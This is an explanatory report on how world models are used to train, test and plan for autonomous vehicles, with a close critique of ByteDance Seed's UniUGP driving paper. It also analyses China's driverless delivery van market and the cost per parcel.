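A developer might start with a real recording of a quiet street. They describe a child or sketch the child's path, and the model produces a few dozen versions with different weather, light and timing. The developer then labels each version with what the vehicle should have done, such as when to start braking and how hard. They discard any version in which something impossible happens and add the rest to the training set.

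A plain video generator can do much of this, since the developer supplies the action afterwards. Tan Dai of Volcano Engine has said that some embodied intelligence companies already use Seedance this way. Li Yutong reports that Tan considers video generation a very effective route to world models because developers can learn from the huge amount of existing video.

The risk is that the generated physics is wrong and nobody notices. In July 2026, researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore published Apple-π, a test of whether video models obey physical laws. The best model scored only 0.473. According to Li Yutong, the researchers concluded that the models mostly match surface patterns and have no stable representation of the physical state of a scene. If cars in the generated clips stop slightly too quickly on wet roads, driving software trained on those clips will brake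 too late.

### Testing a driving policy in simulation

A policy is the part of the software that chooses actions from what the sensors detect. For years, developers have tested new policies by replaying old recordings to them, but the other cars in a recording can't react. If the new policy changes lane a second earlier than the original driver did, the car behind carries on as it did in the recording, perhaps straight through the test vehicle. Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026) reported that Wang Liang of Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go robotaxis, used this example in November 2026.

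A world model allows a test in which the scene reacts:

1. The world model gives the policy a few seconds of camera video.
2. The policy chooses an action, such as moving left.
3. The world model generates what the cameras would show next, including how other road users respond.
4. The policy sees the new frames and chooses again. This continues until the trip is over or something goes wrong, and the developer scores the result.

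Engineers call this closed-loop testing. It appeals mainly because testing on real roads is expensive. Before a new version of Baidu's model carries passengers, the company drives it more than 700,000 km on real roads with a safety operator on board. Baidu has an interest in promoting its own world model, Apollo World, but its criticism of replay applies to anyone's recordings.

In closed-loop tests, each generated frame becomes part of the input for the next one, so small errors can build up. ReSim generates four seconds at a time, and overtaking a truck may well take longer. A more basic problem is that if the world model underestimates risk, a policy that takes too many risks will pass the test.

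### Choosing among actions by predicted outcome

The same kind of model can help the vehicle choose a path. In ReSim, several policies each propose one. The world model generates a short video of what would happen on each path, and a second model, Video2Reward, scores each video. The vehicle takes the highest-scoring path. Yang and colleagues trained the scoring model in CARLA, which records collisions and other faults automatically. On NAVSIM, a benchmark made from real driving, choosing between policies this way improved performance by 25%.

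An invented example shows where it can go wrong. A driverless delivery van comes up behind a stopped truck. Overtaking the truck would save 30 seconds compared with waiting. The developer treats a collision as equivalent to a delay of 1,000,000 seconds, so the expected penalty is the probability of a collision multiplied by that figure.

| | Risk of collision | Expected cost | Time saved | Better choice |
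|---|---|---|---|---|
| True risk | 1 in 10,000 | 100 seconds | 30 seconds | Wait |
| Risk the model predicts | 1 in 100,000 | 10 seconds | 30 seconds | Overtake |

The van should wait, but it pulls out. Each time it does, it loses 70 seconds on average, nearly all of it from very rare but very bad crashes.

The model could still do very well in most tests. Over 100,000 overtakes, the true risk produces about ten collisions and the model predicts one, an error of nine that would barely change a score averaged over all driving. The van's decision depends on whether the model's estimate is above or below the break-even risk of about 1 in 33,000. If the true risk were one in a million and the model predicted one in ten million, the estimate would be too low by the same factor of ten, but overtaking would still be the right choice.

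One predicted video per path isn't enough to estimate the van's risk. If an overtake goes wrong once in 10,000 attempts, even a perfect model would show a safe one 9,999 times out of 10,000. Estimating the risk requires either generating many possible futures or training another model to recognise danger before anything has gone wrong.

Yang and colleagues found that world models trained only on recordings of human driving, which contain few crashes, tend to predict a safe outcome even for an unsafe action. In one of their comparisons, the world model Vista failed to follow a steering command that should have taken the vehicle off the road.

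ReSim addresses this with data from the CARLA simulator, which includes vehicles that steer and change speed at random. The data also helped with ordinary driving. ReSim scored 0.86 for following a path on the Waymo recordings, compared with 1.18 without the simulator clips (lower is better). Human raters also preferred its videos of hazardous manoeuvres to those of the other models. But random driving in a simulator teaches a model what a crash looks like, not how often overtaking a truck on a real street leads to one, and the van's decision depends on that frequency.

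### World models and VLA models

In 2026 the car industry largely agreed on using world models for training and testing, but not as the driving software itself. For driving, leading carmakers were still building vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take in images and text and output actions, often after some reasoning in words. 36Kr therefore overstated the agreement when it wrote in July that world models had become the industry's consensus.

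XPeng uses both kinds. In November 2025 it presented VLA 2.0 as a model that goes from camera images to driving actions without first describing the scene in words, so language plays a smaller role than the name suggests. X-World, which XPeng's researchers described in a 2026 paper of the same name, is a world model in the strict sense. It takes recent video from the car's cameras and a planned sequence of actions, and generates what the cameras would record next. Its main purpose is to evaluate driving models, including XPeng's VLA, without taking a car onto the road.

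Li Auto kept a larger role for language and evidently sees vision-language-action models and world models as compatible. Its MindVLA-o1, announced in March 2026, handles vision, language and action in one model. It also contains a world model, which predicts how the scene is likely to develop in a compressed form instead of drawing every frame.

The argument for using language is that text contains knowledge that driving recordings lack. A VLA that has learned from the internet may understand a handwritten sign telling drivers to use the other entrance, even if its driving data includes no such sign. A passenger can also tell it where to stop, and an engineer can read its reasoning after a mistake. But words are slow to generate and not very precise. "Slow down for the cyclist" doesn't specify how hard to brake, and the reasoning a model writes down may not be what determined its action.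 A world model handles distances and speeds more directly, but it needs a separate way to judge which of its predicted futures is desirable.

Some of the consensus is also just agreement on a fashionable name. Gasgoo noted that companies were using "world model" for video generators, 3D spaces that people can walk around, and models that predict the effects of actions. Chinese investors put 66.6 billion yuan (nearly $10 billion) into companies connected with world models in the first seven months of 2026, and 58 of the 64 companies in the field raised money, according to a report cited by Li Yutong. One investor told a conference that startups were now embarrassed to ask for funding without mentioning world models. The founder of a world-model startup compared the stretching of the term to the earlier hype about the metaverse.

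### Why a world model team would want vehicles

Recordings from a carmaker's vehicles pair camera images with the driver's actions, so they contain both the observations and the actions in the formula above. Douyin has an enormous amount of video, including plenty of road footage, but a phone clip filmed from a passenger seat doesn't record the driver's actions. A developer can learn what traffic looks like from such a clip, but much less about what happens when a driver brakes.

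The AI investor Guo Tao made a similar assessment of ByteDance in September. He told Li Yutong that the company's strengths were its video, its user data and its experience with large-scale computing, and that its weaknesses were a lack of physical interaction data from robots and virtual reality and limited experience with 3D and physics simulation. The data shortage extends beyond ByteDance. According to analysts cited by CFi, the world has about 500,000 hours of high-quality interaction data from real machines, and training a general model for robots would take on the order of 10 million. These figures are rough at best, since they come from what is partly a stock recommendation.

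By this argument, a fleet of delivery vans could be worth running even if the deliveries lost money, and a research team might have a reason to care about logistics.

But the argument is weaker than it looks for basic control, because developers can work with few labelled recordings. ReSim's 173,000 labelled clips total at most about 235 hours of driving, and half of that came from a simulator. Developers can also recover actions from unlabelled video. Google's first Genie model, in 2024, learned to do this from ordinary internet footage, according to Zimubang. ReSim includes a component that infers the vehicle's path from a series of frames. ByteDance could do a fair amount of driving research with public datasets and its own computers.

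A fleet would help with rare events. If each van in the invented example passes ten stopped trucks a day, one van would need 27 years to collect 100,000 overtakes, and 1,000 vans would need ten days. At the true risk, though, those overtakes would include about ten collisions, which no operator could accept in exchange for data. The operator of a real fleet would have to keep safety staff involved and learn from near misses. The fleet's data would still show how other drivers behave around a stopped truck, while a simulator relies on assumptions about that behavior.

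Someone in the industry told 36Kr that a general world model is not the same as one for driving, but that ByteDance could close the gap with computing power, traffic data and hiring. *ReSim* supports both points. A general video model was a good starting point, but it became useful for driving only after training on driving data with actions attached. However, four-second clips and benchmark scores are not enough to show that a van can be trusted on a street with nobody on board. The technology ByteDance is building for headsets also doesn't need to be as accurate, because a car that stops a metre too late in a game injures nobody, while a real one could hit a pedestrian.

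Computing power is the easiest of the three for ByteDance. Traffic data is the hardest, at least the kind that also records driving actions, because ByteDance has no service on the road. Customers of Volcano Engine's training platforms have such recordings, but storing a carmaker's data does not give ByteDance the right to train on it. ByteDance can pay well to hire people, but keeping them is harder. More than 70 left Seed in about a year, according to an April 2026 summary on DoNews. Seed had already published a research paper on driving, UniUGP, in December 2025.

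## December 2025: ByteDance Seed's research paper on driving

Seed published *UniUGP* (Lu, Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) on 11 December 2025, seven months before 36Kr's report. The paper describes a model that explains a traffic scene in words, plans the vehicle's path and generates a video of what should happen next. It is strong evidence that Seed was doing driving research by then, but much weaker evidence that the model drives well, because the researchers only compared its plans with recordings. It has little bearing on whether ByteDance planned an autonomous driving business.

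### The problem

Driving systems tend to fail in rare situations, which engineers call the long tail. Lu and colleagues blame this on gaps in both main approaches. VLA models can't use the large amount of unannotated driving video, and world models can't reason in words or follow instructions. A few earlier systems, such as FSDrive and Doe-1, already combined video prediction with planning, but according to the paper's comparison, none could write out its reasoning or change its path when told to.

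The "unlabelled" clips used to train UniUGP to predict video lacked only written descriptions and still included the vehicle's path. ByteDance therefore couldn't apply the published method directly to road footage from Douyin.

### How the model works

UniUGP takes in recent camera frames, the vehicle's recent movements and a text instruction such as "turn left". It has three parts:

1. The understanding model writes the reasoning, one piece of text at a time. It is built on Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model from Alibaba, in the version with 3 billion parameters.
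2. The planner outputs the path as a series of positions over the next few seconds.
3. The video generator shows what the camera would record if the vehicle followed that path. It is built on Wan2.1, also from Alibaba.

The ByteDance team used models from Alibaba, a competitor, for both jobs, which is a little surprising because Seed has its own. Developers can freely download and modify the Alibaba models, which suits a paper that other researchers are supposed to build on.

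The planner uses a method called flow matching. During training, the software mixes the recorded path $a$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$a_\tau = \tau a + (1-\tau)\epsilon$$

At $\tau = 0$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $\tau = 1$ it is the recorded path. The planner receives the mixture and learns to predict the difference $\epsilon - a$. Subtracting $(1-\tau)$ times that difference from the mixture gives the recorded path $a$. When the planner is in use, there is no recorded path, so it starts from noise and removes it until a path remains. The video generator works the same way, with frames in place of positions.

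The understanding model and the planner have separate weights but share their attention layers, where each piece of the input draws information from the others. The planner can therefore respond to traffic cones in the picture even if they don't appear in the written reasoning. The video generator runs afterwards, using the past frames, the internal state of the understanding model and a path. In training, that path is the recorded one about half the time and the planner's estimate the other half.

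No information from the finished video goes back to the planner. A developer can switch off the video generator to save computing power, and according to Lu and colleagues the other two parts work just as well without it. While ReSim uses its videos to choose between paths, UniUGP predicts video mainly as a training exercise. The idea is that a model has to register distant objects that are about to matter in order to predict the next few seconds well.

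Training minimises a weighted sum of three errors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = 0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{und}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{plan}} + 0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}$$

The first term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{und}}$, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next piece of text. It is about 0.1 if that probability was 90% and 2.3 if it was 10%. The other two terms measure how far the predicted differences for the path and the video were from the true ones.

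No term in the paper's loss function compares the model's reasoning with its planned path, although the introduction says the loss enforces logical reasoning, smooth paths and coherent video. If the model writes "slow down" but outputs a path at constant speed, training penalises each output only for missing its own target. The paper lists as a limitation that the reasoning and the path can disagree, for example when it is unclear what a pedestrian will do.

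Training has four stages. The first uses Impromptu VLA, a public collection of about 80,000 clips that Chi et al. (2025) selected from eight older datasets. This stage also uses questions that Seed's researchers wrote.

| Stage | Parts in training | Data | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Understanding | Questions about rare events; Impromptu VLA | 1 million |
| 2 | Planning and video | Five public driving datasets, including nuScenes and Waymo | 4 million |
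| 3 | Understanding | Written reasoning about driving decisions | 1 million |
| 4 | All three | 10% from stage 1, 40% from stage 2, 50% from stage 3 | 4 million |

Each stage ran on 64 chips. If each step took one second, which is only a guess, 10 million steps would take about 116 days. That much computing would be a serious commitment for a university laboratory, but not for ByteDance.

### The data and its flaws

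For rare events, Lu and colleagues used six existing collections, including dashcam videos of accidents and pictures of small obstacles on the road. They relied most on a Waymo dataset of 4,021 real driving segments, chosen for events that make up less than 0.003% of daily driving. They then turned the labels into exercises.

Some are true-or-false questions about whether a scene contains a small, unusual object or an accident. Others are multiple-choice questions about which road users an accident involves. The wording is sometimes poor. "Long-tailed" is jargon for rare, but a few variants of the question ask about "small items with long tails", as if the items had actual tails. Some variants of the accident question ask whether an accident has happened and others ask whether one could, even though the correct answers would differ for a near miss. UniUGP could learn the intended meanings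 from its training, but a general model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o couldn't, so its scores may be too low if it received the same wording.

To get examples of reasoning, the researchers gave an unnamed vision-language model the camera images, the vehicle's movements over the previous four seconds and the path it took over the next five. The model had to describe the scene, pick out up to three important objects, infer what they would do and explain the driver's action. People then corrected the results.

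Showing the annotating model the outcome keeps its explanation consistent with what happened, but the model may then explain the decision using facts the driver didn't have. The prompt includes several warnings against this, but then instructs the model to use future images and positions when inferring what other road users intend. UniUGP seems to have learned to do this too. In one published example, its reasons for stopping at a red light include a temporary stop sign "in the future image", although the understanding model runs before the video generator and so can't have received such an image. Stopping was still correct, but the example is a reason to doubt that the written reasoning faithfully describes how the model decided.

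The instruction exercises have a weakness, which is that the instruction always matches what the driver did. The researchers classified each recorded path as a left turn, a right turn or straight ahead, and gave the model that label as its instruction. A harder test would tell the model to turn left where the driver went straight.

### A construction site, from camera to path

One difficult scene in the paper is a wide, palm-lined street with workers and traffic cones some way ahead. UniUGP receives the frames and the vehicle's past path, which is straight. The understanding model identifies the construction area as a danger and writes that the vehicle may slow down to avoid a collision and obey the rules for road works.

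The planner then produces a path. The paper doesn't include the path for this scene, but an invented example shows what it should look like. The vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second and the path has four positions per second. At a steady speed, the positions are 2.5 metres apart and the vehicle covers 50 metres in five seconds. If it brakes gently, at 1 metre per second squared, the positions get closer together and it covers only 37.5 metres in that time. The video generator would use this slower path and show the cones approaching more slowly.

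A version of UniUGP without the video generator missed the construction site. It described a wide road with few vehicles and recommended driving steadily while watching for pedestrians. GPT-4o commented on the palm trees and guessed that the city was Phoenix. The researchers chose this scene to illustrate their point, so it doesn't show how often video training makes such a difference.

### Results

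The researchers' own benchmark gives a better idea of that. The path error in the table is the distance between the planned and recorded positions after three seconds. GPT-4o graded the reasoning.

| Model | Small objects | Road users in an accident | Accident prediction | Reasoning | Path error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.2% | 63.5% | 72.8% | 0.55 | 2.63 m |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 75.8% | 74.9% | 81.5% | 0.72 | 1.94 m |
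| UniUGP without video generation | 83.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% | 0.80 | 1.72 m |
| UniUGP without written reasoning | 86.5% | 85.7% | 93.2% | 0.83 | 1.58 m |
| UniUGP | 89.3% | 88.6% | 95.8% | 0.88 | 1.45 m |

UniUGP's lead over the two general models is not very informative. They had no special training for these tasks, while UniUGP had trained on data from the same collections.

The comparison between versions of UniUGP is more useful. Removing video generation added 0.27 metres to the path error, about twice as much as removing the written reasoning. Since the video generator can be off while the model plans, the benefit must come from training with it, which is the paper's central claim. This evidence is decent but not conclusive, because the paper gives only one figure per version and no margin of error. It's also unclear what the researchers removed from the version "without" reasoning,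 since it still has a reasoning score.

The paper also has results on nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 urban scenes of about 20 seconds each. UniUGP's planned positions were 1.23 metres from the recorded ones on average, with a collision rate of 0.33%. Both were the best results among the compared systems that used only the front camera. UniAD, an older system with more cameras and more detailed labels, did better on both, at 1.03 metres and 0.31%. The abstract's claim of state-of-the-art decision-making is therefore too strong for this test.

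UniUGP's lead was small even among front-camera systems. Epona, a world model that also plans, scored 1.25 metres and had a collision rate of 0.36%. If that rate is a share of the 6,019 validation samples, UniUGP had about two fewer collisions than Epona.

UniUGP narrowly beat Epona again on video quality, scoring 7.4 against 7.5 on a measure for single frames and 75.9 against 82.8 on one for whole videos (lower is better). These measures compare the statistics of generated and real footage, so a clip that looks like a real street can score well even if a truck in it turns the wrong way. On DriveLM, a set of questions about driving scenes, UniUGP scored 0.59 and FSDrive 0.57.

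### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

The planning results all come from open-loop tests, as the nuScenes measurements are usually called, for example in *OneDrive* (2026). In an open-loop test, the model receives a recorded scene and outputs a path, which software compares with the recording without any vehicle following it. In a closed-loop test, a real or simulated vehicle carries out the model's plan, so each action affects what the model sees next.

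A model can do well in open-loop tests and badly in closed-loop ones. A planner that drifts 20 centimetres to the left every three seconds would have an open-loop error of 0.2 metres after three seconds, compared with 1.95 for UniUGP on nuScenes. The error would never grow, because each test starts again from the recorded position. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle would be 2 metres too far left after half a minute, possibly in the next lane. A cautious planner that brakes for a pedestrian when the human driver didn't may well be the better driver, but its open-loop score would be terrible. Braking at 2 metres per second squared from 10 metres per second would leave it 9 metres behind the recorded position after three seconds.

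According to the supplement to *WAM Flow* (2026), work on the NAVSIM benchmark has established that open-loop distance barely correlates with closed-loop performance. UniUGP's 1.23 metres is therefore almost no evidence of how it would drive. The collision rate is somewhat more relevant, but the other road users in a recording can't react to the planned path.

Closed-loop tests were available. Chi et al. reported closed-loop collision results for models trained on Impromptu VLA, which UniUGP also used in its first stage. In *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested their model on closed-loop benchmarks and also reduced the time it needs to produce an action by 86%.

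UniUGP has one component of a closed-loop test, a video generator that can follow different paths from the same starting point, but a full test needs more. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a world model that runs with a real driving policy and a traffic simulator, and has to deliver each chunk of video within a time limit. Lu and colleagues didn't build such a system, and they list closed-loop systems and real-world testing as future work.

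The researchers used no real vehicle and don't report how fast their system runs. They say only that the video generator needs too much computing power for real-time use on small onboard computers. Speed matters because a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second travels 5 metres during a half-second delay. The paper doesn't describe any of its data as coming from delivery vehicles or suggest deliveries as a use. It mentions such vehicles only as obstacles, in a prompt that lists parked delivery trucks among the rare objects to look for.

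Some of these gaps are common across the field. *A Latent-Centric Perspective on World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, Dong and Shao, 2026) found that researchers still lacked a unified way to connect the design of a world model's internal representations with safety in closed-loop driving.

### The authors and Zhou Chang's team

Seven people wrote the UniUGP paper, and five of them list ByteDance Seed as an affiliation. Hao Lu, the first author, was a doctoral student at the Guangzhou campus of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and did the work as an intern at Seed. Lu led the project with Yuanfei Luo of Seed. Lu's supervisor in Guangzhou, Ying-Cong Chen, is the corresponding author. The paper lists Guangfeng Jiang as an independent researcher.

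Zhou Chang is not an author. His name appears only in UniUGP's reference list, as a co-author of an earlier Qwen paper from his time at Alibaba. UniUGP doesn't name a team within Seed. The page for Seed's *Multimodal Interaction & World Model* team features a selection of three papers. UniUGP isn't one of them, but the team could still have worked on it.

Lu's homepage gives the topic of the internship, which began in June 2025, as "Unified Generation, Understanding, and Action of Multimodal Large Models". This is close to what Zhou's team works on, but it doesn't mention driving. Lu had worked on driving perception at Phigent Robotics and on reconstructing moving scenes at the University of California, Berkeley. UniUGP may have started as general research on combining models, with driving as the test case because the intern knew the field. If so, it is weaker evidence of ByteDance's interest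 in vehicles than its title suggests. But it was more than a student's side project, because a Seed employee helped lead it and Seed put its name on the result.

### Other driving papers with links to ByteDance

UniUGP seems to be the only driving paper from 2025 or 2026 that clearly came from ByteDance. A few others have looser links.

*DrivingGPT* (Chen, Wang and Zhang, 2025) treats simulation and planning as one task. Its model handles images and driving actions as a single sequence and predicts what comes next, much as a language model continues a text. Yuqi Wang, the second author, is now a researcher at ByteDance and published on driving world models as early as 2024. But a preprint of *DrivingGPT* was out in 2024, and nothing in the published version connects it with ByteDance. The paper is evidence that ByteDance employs someone with relevant expertise, but it doesn't show that the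 company paid for the research.

Lu also co-wrote *4D Driving Scene Generation With Stereo Forcing*, which appeared in September 2025, during the internship. None of the Seed employees who worked on UniUGP is a co-author, so the paper may have been university work. *DrivingRecon*, a 2025 paper on reconstructing driving scenes in 3D, has several of Lu's Berkeley advisers as co-authors and probably dates from that internship.

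### Why a paper is weak evidence of a business

UniUGP makes 36Kr's report more believable because it shows that Seed had people who could do driving research and had given them computing power for it well before July 2026. But the paper also fits ByteDance's own description of its work as early exploration in physical AI, so it doesn't help much in choosing between the two accounts.

Companies with very different plans publish this kind of research. *Learning Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Tang et al., April 2026) presents a model that, like UniUGP, combines future frames, reasoning and planning. Its authors work at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Huawei, which sells driving systems to carmakers. Someone who read only the two papers could not tell which company had a driving business. Other researchers treat UniUGP as an ordinary part of the literature,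 and *DriveFoundry* (2026) cites it alongside many similar systems.

Private driving data would be a better clue, because a company preparing to put vans on the road would want a large set of recordings, preferably from its own vehicles. Li et al. (2026), in *DriveVLA-W0*, trained on an in-house driving dataset 680 times larger than the public NAVSIM benchmark and found that adding a world model helped more as the data grew. UniUGP relies on existing datasets and mentions no private recordings. ByteDance could have been collecting some without publishing anything about it, but evidence of that would have to come from vehicles, permits or customers rather than from Seed's papers.

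## 2025 and 2026: driverless delivery vehicles in China

Driverless logistics, the use that 36Kr named, was a working business in China by mid-2026. More than 55,000 delivery vans without a driver's cab were on the country's roads, and about nine in ten came from two companies, Zelos and Neolix. These vans can deliver a parcel more cheaply than a driven van if they carry enough parcels and each remote operator oversees many vans. ByteDance could easily afford a fleet, but its reason for running one is less clear because courier companies control most of the routes.

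### From the depot to the parcel station

A parcel in a Chinese city usually goes from a courier company's local depot to a parcel station, a shop or set of lockers where residents collect their orders. Driverless vans carry parcels from the depot to the station, and couriers still carry parcels to people's doors. Internet Info Agency reported that Neolix's founder, Yu Enyuan, said in April 2026 that couriers work about ten hours a day and spend four of them on transport.

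Beijing's trial rules, *北京市无人配送车道路测试与商业示范管理办法（试行）*, limit driverless delivery vans to 3 metres long and 1.1 metres wide, and require them to use the bicycle lane at no more than 15 km/h. Other cities allow larger vans. According to iResearch's industry white paper *2025年中国无人城配车行业白皮书* (2026), the largest hold 12 cubic metres and carry about 1,800 kg, but parcel companies mostly use vans of 4 to 6 cubic metres. A recent Neolix system has 12 cameras, one lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and an Nvidia Orin computer.

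A normal trip has three steps:

1. Staff at the depot load the van, then set its route and departure time on a phone or computer.
2. The van drives to the station by itself, while an operator in an office can follow it on a screen.
3. Staff at the station unload it, put in any outgoing parcels and send it back.

A postal parcel station in Luoyang, Henan province, has run one van this way for a year. Its manager told Dahe Daily that the van sets off after 8:30 to miss the rush hour and is out for about half an hour (*交警吐槽“它听不懂人话，根本不听指挥”*, 2026). It gives a spoken warning when an obstacle is about 2 metres away and brakes to a stop at about 1.5 metres. These distances can only work at low speed. To stop within 1.5 metres from 30 km/h, a van would have to brake at 23 metres per second squared, more than twice what ordinary tyres can manage, so at higher speeds it must react much earlier.

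Until recently, a company had to make a detailed map of a city before its vans could work there. In *奇瑞长安东风集体入局* (Tian Zhe, 2026), Zelos co-founder Zhou Qing says this mapping can cost several hundred yuan per kilometre. "Mapless" systems rely on live sensor data instead, which brings the mapping cost close to zero. Zelos and Neolix both promote these systems, but Zelos expected its vans to have driven only about 40,000 km with them by the end of August 2026, compared with the 60 million km its vans had covered in total by the end of 2025.

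When the software can't find a safe way forward, the van stops and waits. On 24 November 2026 a vegetable delivery van in Xi'an sat through a green light for several minutes with nothing in front of it, while buses queued behind. According to Phoenix's *无人配送车停路口不走，多辆公交车被堵* (2026), the operator said that the cameras had probably detected an obstacle that wasn't there, and that in such cases staff have to get the van moving again remotely. Remote help isn't always enough. The Luoyang van froze twice after emergency braking, and the station had to send someone out.

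If nobody from the company notices, the police have to find the operator. Zhang Zhifeng (2026) described the usual procedure in *节约成本数百万，无人车带来的麻烦谁买单？*: a resident calls the police, the police phone the company, and the company drives the van away remotely. If that takes too long, the police call a tow truck. Even a simple parking complaint often takes tens of minutes to resolve. In Xingtai, Hebei province, a frozen van reportedly blocked a road for more than three hours until a forklift removed it, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a blog post that China.com republished.

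### Is this easier than carrying passengers?

Driverless delivery is in most ways easier than carrying passengers. At a braking rate of 4 metres per second squared, a van travelling at 30 km/h needs about 9 metres to stop, while a robotaxi travelling at 60 km/h needs about 35. Nobody is on board the van to be hurt or to complain about a jerky ride, so developers can make it very cautious. The operator can also choose easy streets and quiet hours, whereas a robotaxi has to go where its passenger wants. iResearch counted about 30,000 driverless delivery vans and just over 5,000 robotaxis in China at the end of 2025.

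However, slow roads can still be difficult to drive on. A van in a bicycle lane meets pedestrians, parked cars and people riding electric scooters the wrong way, and it has nobody on board who can talk to a police officer. One officer in eastern Henan told Dahe Daily about vans that kept edging forward on a green light while police were holding traffic for schoolchildren. The officers eventually moved people out of the way and let the vans go first.

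Experience with cars may not transfer well either. Zhou Qing argued that companies with driving software for cars will have to collect new data, because delivery vans have different sensors, speeds, road positions and tasks. Zhou has an interest in discouraging newcomers, but the differences are real. Ren Liangliang of the van maker Yika Zhiche told Tian that algorithms will decide the competition over the next two years and hardware will matter less, a more encouraging view for a company like ByteDance.

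### Zelos, Neolix and their customers

China's fleet of driverless delivery vans grew from around 10,000 in 2024 to 47,000 in the first quarter of 2026, according to China Daily's *Autonomous vehicles working in public service sector set to surge*. A survey by a logistics trade association found more than 55,000 by the middle of 2026, nearly twice as many as a year earlier, according to Economic Daily's *无人配送车驶入规模化路口* (2026).

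| | Zelos | Neolix |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2021 | 2018 |
| Latest fleet | Over 30,000 in China (November 2026) | Over 30,000 worldwide (October 2026) |
| Cities | Over 300 (end of 2025) | Over 320 (October 2026) |
| Latest large funding round | Over $300 million (February 2026) | Nearly $400 million (October 2026) |
| Some of its customers | China Post, ZTO, YTO, RT-Mart | SF Express, JD Logistics, China Post, IKEA |

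It is hard to say whether Neolix or Zelos has more vehicles. *Driver shortages shape Neolix's autonomous push into overseas delivery markets* (Browning, 2026) takes Neolix's total from the company, and that total includes vehicles abroad. In September, Zhang put Neolix's fleet in China at only 17,000 vans, or about 36% of the market, and Zelos's at nearly 30,000. But 17,000 is 36% of the 47,000 vans in service in the first quarter, so the Neolix figure was probably several months old. Zelos is more likely to be ahead in China, partly because it took over the vans of Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics company, in early 2026.

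Neolix's mileage figures also seem inconsistent. Yu said in August that its vehicles had driven 220 million km and were adding more than 1 million a day, according to Internet Info Agency. In October the company gave a total of more than 260 million km. That suggests an increase of roughly 650,000 km a day, or about 23 km per vehicle, unless the October figure was out of date.

Both companies have raised large sums. Neolix's October round brought its total funding to more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion), according to TechNode's *Autonomous delivery vehicle maker Neolix raises nearly $400 million* (2026). Boyu Capital and a state-backed national fund led the round. Zelos reached a valuation of 10 billion yuan after its February round, according to KrASIA's *Zelos achieves RMB 10 billion valuation after new fundraise*. Rino.ai, usually ranked third, is much smaller. It raised nearly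 $68 million in one round and was aiming for a fleet of 5,000 vehicles by 2026, according to TMTPost's *Chinese Autonomous Driving Startup Rino.ai Raises Nearly $68 Million*.

Cheaper vehicles made much of this growth possible. A Neolix van cost an estimated 300,000 to 500,000 yuan to make in 2021, and less than 100,000 in 2025, Browning reported. By August 2026, the company was telling Tian that the cost could be $10,000 or less. The carmaker Chery has built six vehicle platforms for driverless logistics, and another carmaker, Dongfeng, makes and sells vans that use Zelos's driving system. But Ren said that nearly all the carmakers his company dealt with had stopped after a few dozen vans. iResearch found in April that only a few of the leading van companies had begun to make a profit.

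Parcel companies were the first big customers, and China Post's 2025 plan to lease about 7,000 vans was the industry's largest single order. About 60% of the vans in service in mid-2026 were replacing human work in last-mile delivery, according to Economic Daily. Demand from other uses is growing, and Neolix said more than half of its sales came from groceries, fresh food, pharmacies and other uses outside express delivery, according to EVMagz's *Neolix expands autonomous logistics offering with RoboVan portfolio and AI fleet platform*. In Qingdao, customers can order a Neolix van through the ride-hailing company Didi. In a sample of orders from March 2026, iResearch found an average price of about 31 yuan, compared with 93 yuan for a small van with a driver.

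### What it costs to move one parcel

The cost per parcel, $c$, is the yearly cost of a van divided by the number of parcels it carries in a year:

$$c = \frac{V + S + E + W/N}{P}$$

Here $V$ is the yearly cost of the vehicle, $S$ is the software fee, and $E$ covers energy, insurance and maintenance. $W$ is a remote operator's yearly pay, $N$ is the number of vans each operator supervises, and $P$ is the number of parcels.

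iResearch gives a price of 125,000 yuan (about $18,000) and spreads it over five years, so $V$ is 25,000 yuan. Neolix and Zelos used to charge for software separately but now sell complete vehicles, so the price probably includes it and $S$ is zero. Energy costs 6,000 yuan a year. iResearch's total for the driverless van contains nothing for insurance, maintenance or remote staff, which makes it look too cheap. Adding the 3,600 yuan that iResearch allows for insuring and maintaining a driven van brings $E$ to 9,600.

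The operator's pay and workload have to be assumptions. Suppose an operator earns 72,000 yuan a year, the same as iResearch's van driver, and supervises ten vans. For parcels, SF Express's 80 vans in Shenzhen carried about 72,000 a day outside peak periods, according to Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *City builds China’s first urban unmanned delivery network*. That is 900 per van per day, or 328,500 a year if the vans run every day:

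$$c = \frac{25{,}000 + 0 + 9{,}600 + 7{,}200}{328{,}500} \approx 0.13 \text{ yuan}$$

This is close to what KrASIA reported for Zelos's customers, whose cost per parcel fell from 0.2 yuan to 0.1 yuan. By iResearch's figures, a van with a driver costs 98,800 yuan a year, including the driver. If it also carried 900 parcels a day, each parcel would cost 0.30 yuan, more than twice the driverless cost.

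But a van with a driver may carry far more parcels. SF said its 80 driverless vans could do the work of 35 people with 35 ordinary vehicles. At that ratio, each ordinary vehicle would carry about 2,060 parcels a day, and the cost per parcel would fall to 0.13 yuan, almost the same as for the driverless van.

| Case | Parcels per van per day | Cost per parcel |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless, ten vans per operator | 900 | 0.127 yuan |
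| The same, but each van carries more | 2,000 | 0.057 yuan |
| The same, but vans cost half as much | 900 | 0.089 yuan |
| The same, but vans last three years instead of five | 900 | 0.178 yuan |
| Driverless, three vans per operator | 900 | 0.178 yuan |
| Driverless, one van per operator | 900 | 0.325 yuan |
| Driven van, equal load | 900 | 0.301 yuan |
| Driven van, at SF's ratio | 2,060 | 0.132 yuan |

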